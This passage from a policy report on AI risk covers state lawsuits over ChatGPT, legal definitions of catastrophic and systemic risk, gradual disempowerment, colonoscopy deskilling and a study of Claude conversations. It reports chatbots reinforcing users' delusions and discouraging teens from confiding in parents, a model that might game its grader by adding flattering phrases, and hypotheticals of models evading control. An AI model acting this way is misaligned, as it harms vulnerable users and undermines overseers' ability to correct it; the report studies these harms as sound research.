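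By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits. Florida had sued in June, British Columbia had sued in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and 42 states were investigating the company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it.

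The states still have to prove these claims. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. It will probably also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) points out that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

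OpenAI's own admissions about the April update stand whatever the courts decide, but they do not prove that the update injured a particular person.

The states may not need to estimate the total harm. They are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, which forbid a company from selling a dangerous product and misleading people about it, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. A court can therefore set a penalty for a harm that no risk assessment has quantified, although the amount reflects the company's conduct more than the size of the harm.

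### Measurement, publicity or litigation

Users' reactions, many of them public, are the best explanation for the rollback. OpenAI acted within three days of completing the release, based on early usage, internal signals and what users were saying. It had no sycophancy test to run, so new measurements did not prompt the decision, and no one had yet sued over the update.

Litigation is also unlikely to have caused the sycophancy tests, which came next. OpenAI promised them in May 2025 and published results on 7 August, nearly three weeks before the Raine family sued. In the same document, OpenAI said it was already working with clinicians on tests for emotional dependency. The suit did not start that work but may have sped it up, since the model update and the new tests both followed in October.

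Litigation probably mattered more for the protections for teenagers. OpenAI launched its teen version two months after Florida sued, in the same month that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young users. According to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI also announced new protections for teens on 30 October 2026, sixteen days after the eight states sued. Sixteen days is little time to build anything, so some of this work was presumably under way before the states filed. Internal records released in the lawsuits could settle the order of events.

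In each of these cases, the decision to act came before measurement. Staff can notice a flattering model by talking to it, but they still need a score to train the next one differently or to see whether the problem is returning.

Pressure from users is less dependable, because users can also object to safer models. ProPakistani reports that some adults found the safer GPT-5 "colder" and said they had lost a friend. By mid-October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had dealt with the serious mental health risks and could offer more expressive personalities again. OpenAI published its first test scores for emotional reliance about two weeks later.

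## Legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic AI risk

Developers no longer decide entirely for themselves which harms to assess. A California law has been in effect since January 2026, a New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that must comply with its AI Act. All three concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. They differ from one another on other harms, and whether a developer has to assess a particular one can depend on a few words in each text.

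### California's definition

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model.

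In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

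1. It gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as loss of property.

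*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists bias, privacy violations, deepfakes and lost jobs among the risks that have already had effects in the real world, and describes loss of human control as less established. The law therefore leaves out some harms that have stronger evidence than others it covers. Legislators knew about the omitted harms, but they seem to have chosen risks by how bad the outcome could be, which they measured in casualties and money.

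Legislators also changed the law to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. However, they lowered the casualty threshold, which an earlier version had set at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law contains no calculation to support either casualty threshold.

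### New York's copy

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

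The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the same three behaviours. Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law. Since New York borrowed the definition, its agreement with California is not independent evidence that 50 casualties or $1 billion is the right threshold.

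### The EU's compulsory and optional risks

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". The European Commission released its code of practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a safety procedure with no minimum number of deaths or euros. The appendices, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give a systemic risk three essential characteristics:

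- It is "specific to high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a "significant impact on the Union market".
- Its impact can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build on the model.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

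Beyond the four compulsory risks, the signatory must also list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, environmental harm and concentration of power. The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic risks of its own model. It must analyse those in the same way as the compulsory four, and can drop the rest.

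OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses measurability to decide whether to track a risk at all. The EU code requires measurability only at a later stage and for fewer risks. Signatories must define measurable capability tiers for the four compulsory risks, but they may use other criteria for any other risk if capability tiers are unsuitable. Their estimates of probability and severity can be entirely qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". The code also endorses the precautionary principle where poor data prevent a complete assessment. A developer that follows the code therefore cannot leave out a systemic risk just because it is hard to measure.

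### How discrimination moved between drafts

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks. The second separated the main risks from "additional" ones for consideration. In the third, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Privacy was on the optional list too.

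*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), blames the draft's treatment of discrimination on a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a risk is systemic only if the abilities of the most advanced models cause it. Discrimination would not qualify, because old or small models can discriminate too. CDT points out that Recital 110 of the Act explicitly names harmful bias and discrimination. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations protested that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

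The final code restored part of what the critics wanted. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, claimed to have secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories must now consider discrimination, privacy and abusive images when identifying risks, but none of these returned to the compulsory list.

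The experts who chaired the drafting defend a narrow scope in a statement published with the code. They say the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they mention "challenging legal constraints". Their argument is about what the Act covers and does not depend on whether anyone can measure discrimination.

The criterion that a risk be specific to advanced models is also hard to apply consistently. Hackenburg's persuasion experiments suggest that a propagandist may not need the most advanced model. This is a reason to doubt that manipulation, which stayed on the compulsory list, is much more specific to advanced models than discrimination is. The drafters could not have relied on the study, which appeared at about the same time as the final code.

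### From legal text to company procedure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework merges the Californian and European definitions. OpenAI (2026) says that its approach is still based on the older Preparedness Framework, which reserves "severe harm" for thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework applies parts of that approach to much smaller catastrophes because the law requires it.

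The merger changed some details. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI refers to "greater than 50 fatalities". An explosion that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI gives that figure only as an example of severe harm, so it may well count such an explosion, but employees would have to check the statute to know that they must count it.

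OpenAI defines tiers of model capability for three of the four compulsory risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine provides. A Tier 2 model can help a novice make a known weapon. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself if given suitable equipment. None of these tiers uses the number 50.

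When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Every six months, it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework.

OpenAI's lack of tiers for harmful manipulation is difficult to reconcile with the EU code, which requires measurable tiers for the four risks that every signatory must assess, including manipulation. The code also requires an estimate of probability and severity. A single word might be enough, but OpenAI does not yet make an estimate for manipulation. Developers may use alternative methods if they can show that these are at least as safe. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, but its framework does not show that this meets that standard. The published framework is a summary, so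 the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI also doesn't say which other risks it considered and rejected. The code requires a developer to tell the AI Office how it searched for risks, but not to publish that account. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI examined discrimination carefully and decided it wasn't systemic, or hardly looked at it.

### One accident, 40,000 losses and a slow decline

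Three hypothetical cases show which words in the legal definitions matter. In the first, an AI model that helps run a chemical plant misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve, killing 60 people. In the second, fraudsters use AI to steal $30,000 from each of 40,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. In the third, engineers who rely on AI get worse at their jobs over fifteen years.

| Harm | California and New York | EU code |
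|---|---|---|
| One accident, 60 deaths | Enough deaths, but probably not one of the three behaviours | Compulsory if it involves loss of control; otherwise the developer must consider it |
| 40,000 thefts, $1.2 billion | Enough money in total, but probably not a "single incident" | May count as harmful manipulation |
| Slow decline in skill | No countable loss, single incident or listed behaviour | The developer decides whether it is systemic |

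The chemical accident passes the casualty threshold and is clearly a single incident, but the state laws may still not cover it. The model did not help with a weapon, an accident usually lacks the intent that murder or assault requires, and the laws do not list manslaughter. They could still apply if the model evaded control, for example by disabling a safety override. If it simply made a mistake while using controls that the operators had given it, even an accident that killed 600 people would probably fall outside the definition.

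Under the EU code, the developer would have to consider major accidents in advance. It might decide that a mistake at one plant could not spread at scale, though that conclusion might not hold if the same model ran hundreds of plants. Even a single death would require the developer to report the accident within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. In California, a single death must be reported if it results from loss of control, but not if it results from an ordinary mistake.

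In the fraud case, theft by false pretences is on the states' list and the total is above $1 billion. But each theft is only 0.003 percent of the threshold, so the threshold is met only if 40,000 thefts can be a "single incident", a phrase neither law defines. A single campaign run by one autonomous system might qualify, but thefts by thousands of criminals working separately almost certainly would not. The criminals' direction of the model might also count as human oversight.

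California's annual review of the law's definitions is unlikely to settle this because it covers only which models and developers are in scope, not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office might be able to clarify the phrase through its rules.

The EU code has no such limit. Its description of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting, which fits mass fraud fairly well. The examples of manipulation in OpenAI's framework are all political, such as election interference, so a team that worked only from that framework could easily overlook fraud, which is common in incident records.

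The decline in engineers' skill meets no part of the state definition. Even if bad engineering killed 60 people over those fifteen years, the deaths would not come from one incident. Under the EU code, a developer could list the decline as a risk to society as a whole. The code treats fast onset and difficulty of reversal as signs of systemic risk, and a slow but lasting loss of skill shows only the second. But these signs only contribute to the judgement, and the developer must also find that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer could argue that people lose skills to weaker tools as well. A critic could answer that engineers stop practising only when a model is good enough to replace their work. Both arguments are plausible, and the developer initially decides which to accept.

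### Kaminski's criticism

In 2023, before any of these texts took effect, the legal scholar Kaminski warned in *Regulating the Risks of AI* about what lawmakers give up when they treat AI's harms as risks to manage instead of using other responses, such as precautionary bans or class action lawsuits. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to fix its problems so that they can. It works best on harms that are easy to quantify, and it can make other harms invisible, as well as the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised. It can also present policy choices as technical ones. It typically does not compensate injured people, and the version common in AI law lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide.

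Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, including the heavily quantitative assessments that American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s and the environmental reviews that serve as a form of democratic oversight. Her criticism of quantification applies most strongly to the first of these.

Her point about quantification only partly fits the state laws. Loss of control is very hard to quantify, yet it appears in all three texts. Bias is easier to test for, but no developer has to treat it as a catastrophic risk or a compulsory systemic risk. The state laws require a harm's consequences to be countable as casualties or lost property, even if its likelihood is hard to estimate. Unfair job rejections count as neither, however many people receive them.

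Her point about policy choices is stronger, though it applies less to the number 50, which elected legislators chose in public as an obvious political compromise, than to the less visible choice of how much risk the public should have to accept. California requires developers to define their own thresholds and describe what they do about them, but sets no standard for either. The EU code goes further by allowing signatories to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves and justify them to the AI Office. A company's judgement about acceptable danger can then look like a technical finding that a model is in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

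### What numerical thresholds are good for

Drafters had practical reasons for using numerical thresholds. Hochul wanted companies to know what the law required. California's review must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue suit these criteria well, because a developer can calculate the first and look up the second. They also spare small companies from duties designed for large ones. The EU code's chairs had a similar aim, and wrote its safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

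These reasons are weaker support for a harm threshold, because nobody can tell in advance whether an accident will kill 49 people or 51. Still, a developer that can be penalized for misleading statements about "catastrophic risk" needs to know what the term means, and a number makes the definition clearer.

The "single incident" rule also has a sensible purpose. Without it, a flaw that cost each of a billion users slightly more than a dollar would pass the $1 billion threshold, and almost any flaw in a popular product would count as catastrophic. But legislators could have prevented this with a less restrictive rule. Adding "or a series of connected incidents" would cover an organised fraud campaign without covering every small flaw.

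The strongest defence of narrow definitions is that other laws still apply. Both state laws make their duties cumulative, so companies must also obey other laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act, which took a broader approach to the development and use of "high-risk" systems. ZwillGen (2025) reported that states were also considering measures on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their personal data. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied mainly on consumer protection law.

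For discrimination, privacy and consumer harm, this answers a good part of Kaminski's objection. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and someone has to show that a company broke a rule. Adding these harms to the state definitions would make developers assess them before release, but it might not stop a release, because neither state forbids releasing a model whose risks are too high. The EU code does require signatories to hold back a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, so the loss of compulsory status matters more there. Other laws also do little about the engineers' declining skill, since nobody has an obvious claim when people gradually get worse at their jobs by relying on a lawful product.

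## Gradual loss of human skill, judgment and control

The harm is diffuse when engineers gradually lose skill by relying on AI, and other human abilities could weaken just as slowly. People may let a chatbot decide what they think of a friend, and governments may come to need their citizens less. Researchers have measured some of these effects in hospitals and chat records, but much of what people worry about remains unmeasured.

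### Why slow harms escape testing

Accident investigations start from a specific event, so they can miss gradual harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions, not caused by any single AI agent, that weakens a society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. If a country's power engineers lost their skills over fifteen years and a storm then caused a month-long blackout, the inquiry would probably begin with the storm.

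Measuring a decline also requires a baseline from before AI. Economists can trace labour's share of US output back more than a century, but they have no comparable record of how far laws or films reflect what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues say in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that we lack "external reference points" for many such systems.

Even with a baseline, a decline in skill may have several causes. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in a skill once they think machines will take it over, so the skill can decline before anyone uses AI for it. A shortage of good translators might come from AI, from the expectation of AI, or from cuts in language teaching. Comparing translators who use AI with those who don't would leave out people who never trained as translators.

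Some effects also appear only across a whole society. A government that taxes AI companies' profits instead of wages has less reason to care whether its citizens can work. This effect depends on all the AI in the economy, so testers who examine each model separately could correctly find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They make six claims:

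1. These systems serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
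5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

The argument depends most on the influence people have without trying. Labour has received about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies need people as workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and police officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

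The early stages of disempowerment might look like success, because people could grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so an official who tracked only wages would see improvement until the collapse began.

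One objection is that earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and still left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those technologies took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may be able to do that work too. This reply is convincing only if AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly everything.

Another objection is that governments, markets and public opinion keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the same links can carry harmful influence, as when tobacco companies used money to sway both politicians and the public. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. If a government supports people whom AI has put out of work, they depend on the state for income while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. The tobacco example only partly supports their argument, though, since governments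 did eventually restrict smoking. Their best answer is that those governments still needed their citizens.

People might also keep their power by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. The comparison with rentier states has a similar weakness, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, although it was already a democracy when it found oil.

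*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios including this one, points out that they both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But progress might be interrupted if unemployed voters turned against AI companies, or if falling consumer demand cut funding for new models. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between countries could defeat one government's attempt to slow down, but it would not obviously prevent a worldwide slump.

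Much of the disagreement is about whether people have influence mainly because others need them. If laws and customs can protect people who contribute nothing economically, the argument is much weaker. The protection of children and pensioners is some evidence that they can, but both groups have working relatives who vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not estimate its probability, so a risk assessor has no figure to enter.

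### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Loss of skill is easier to study where doctors already measure their performance, as they do in colonoscopy. The endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

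Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. Because the clinics used the tool only on some days, as part of a trial, doctors still did some examinations without it. The team compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

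After the tool was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it on and 22.4 percent with it off. A trial that began then would have lacked the earlier baseline of 28.4 percent, so AI would have appeared to improve detection even though both rates were lower than that baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

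It is much less clear that the tool caused the decline. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the clinics' caseload rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra cases mainly to Poland's suspension of a screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists.

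The detection rate with the tool on gives Osmani some support. In an earlier randomised trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth. A similar rise from 28.4 percent would give about 34 percent, but the Polish clinics' rate with the tool on was 25.3 percent. Workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off, although doctors who had come to rely on the tool might also have looked less carefully while using it.

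The decline was uneven across doctors and clinics. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop, while the fall among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

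*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in a Norwegian trial. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

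| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided rate changed significantly. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. The loss would then not be permanent, but it could persist in hospitals that keep using AI, as those that adopt it usually intend to.

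The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a final rate from about 23 to 31 percent, and the low end would be a fall of five points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners also improve with practice, which could hide any harm from the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem of practice with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held up after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study, which seems right. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian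 studies, told Scientific American that more research must confirm the effect and that deskilling has no established remedy.

### Judgment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of judgment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

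Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In typical cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or spies were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

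The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once and told Claude "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never mention it to the chatbot, and most of those with distorted beliefs expressed no regret.

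The AI's ratings are rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms are also a problem when measuring rare harms, as they are in OpenAI's estimates of psychosis among its users. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates and that other companies' chatbots may have very different rates.

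Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to those models, because it was gradual and other things had changed. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, for example, or the mix of conversations they rated may have shifted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering. If Claude then gets better at coding and users submit 400 fewer complaints about bad code, the share rises from 2 to 3.3 percent, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 20.

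Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted against their values. A company that trains on such ratings could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

### When part of the harm stands for the whole

Sharma and colleagues studied situational disempowerment because it was practical to investigate and privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They acknowledge this, but the available data still partly determined what they counted. Someone may come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, or slowly come to trust no other adviser, without any single conversation being alarming.

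Their definition also excludes most loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered, because the lost skill does not stop that person from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. The definition also barely covers who runs the economy. A worker who loses a job to AI may understand exactly what happened and keep the same values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and the earlier *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study says that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. A fall in the Claude figures would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping their influence over society.

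The adenoma detection rate does not show whether patients later developed cancer, or how well a doctor decides what to do about a growth or talks to a frightened patient. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per unaided examination in Poland barely changed after AI was introduced (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

A narrow measure can draw attention away from a wider harm without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer reports each year that "disempowerment" has fallen, based on the rate of severe conversations. Managers set targets for that rate and hire people who can lower it, while anyone worried about lost skills has no comparable figure. Blast damage gained the same advantage over fire damage in the Air Force's nuclear planning. A more specific name, such as "conversations that confirm a delusion", would at least make the rate harder to mistake for a measure of all disempowerment.

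Training a model to improve its score on the measure carries the same danger as OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. Sharma and colleagues checked the AI that graded Claude's answers and found that it had sometimes judged identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained on those grades might learn only to add the phrase. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, warned in 2019 that machine learning would make us better at getting "what we can measure".

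### One model up for release

There is a strong case for excluding gradual harms from release decisions. To justify withholding a model, a company would need some reason to think that this model, rather than AI in general, would weaken human skill or influence. If rivals sell something similar, withholding it mainly shifts revenue to them. Societies may also want to give up some skills, as most people gladly gave up long division, and company executives have no special right to choose which.

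The remedies are mostly up to governments and employers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the work downstream, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that after the levees broke during Hurricane Katrina, the response concentrated on a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. It recommends that organisations deploying an AI system assess particular uses of it, not systemic risks. Kulveit and colleagues propose oversight laws, taxes on AI revenue and international coordination, though they would add that the state is one of the systems at risk.

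This is a good reason not to give developers the final say, but it doesn't justify excusing them from measurement. Governments need evidence to make policy, and Anthropic needed its own users' conversations to study disempowerment at this scale. It is also inconsistent to exclude gradual loss as speculative, because safety frameworks already cover sudden loss of control on limited evidence. The better reason for treating gradual loss differently is that nobody can trace it to one model. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude it too because, although it might count as irremediable, no test of a model closely tracks it.

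Developers could act most directly on conversations. Before releasing a new model, a developer could give it and the old model the same prompts and compare how often each encourages users to hand over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 360 such prompts. They then had a preference model, which scores answers during training, choose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so a developer cannot assume that ordinary training will remove them.

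In a limited release, the company could then assign users at random to the old or the new model. Both groups would be exposed to the same news over the same week, which would remove most of the problems with baselines and competing causes. Suppose the new model raises the rate of severe belief distortion by half, from 0.076 to 0.114 percent. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 100,000 conversations with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. A large developer could collect that many very quickly. If the new model did clearly worse, the company could delay the launch without estimating the total harm to society. It would still have to decide how much worse is too much, perhaps with the help of break-even analysis.

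Evidence about skill would usually arrive too late to inform decisions about the model that prompted the question. The Polish doctors had to use their tool for months before anyone could look for a decline. Hospitals could keep some AI-free days and track unaided performance. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Williams and Scurrell suspect that handing a task to AI does more damage while someone is still learning it, but present this as something to measure, not a finding. If they are right, a developer could change how its product responds to students, for example by asking for an attempt before showing an answer.

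No result from one model could settle whether the risk of gradual disempowerment, in the full sense, should prevent its release. A developer could still publish how often customers let its models spend money or make major decisions without a person's approval, two of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. Each company sees only its own customers, so a statistical agency would have to combine the figures. The agency would have to start soon for the data to include years when people still made most of those decisions.

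## Reactor fires and melting ice sheets: two omissions that were corrected

As far as the public record shows, US war planners never added fire to their damage estimates. American nuclear regulators also omitted fires inside power stations at first, but then began to count them. Climate scientists later did the same for ice sheets sliding into the sea. Both groups began counting these processes before they could predict them well.

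### A study that gave fire no figure

In August 1974 the US government released a draft of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first full attempt to calculate how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Its analysts broke each accident into a chain of failures, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the results. In the final version they put the chance of a core melt at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

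The draft did not quantify the risk of large electrical fires. According to *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued with the final study, the team had considered these fires only qualitatively. It judged that a fire was unlikely to start near the main cables, that crews would contain it, and that the distance between cables would prevent a large release of radioactivity. The analysts therefore first left fire out because they thought the risk was small. They later said they had too little data on industrial fires for a general estimate, which means their first judgement had little evidence behind it either.

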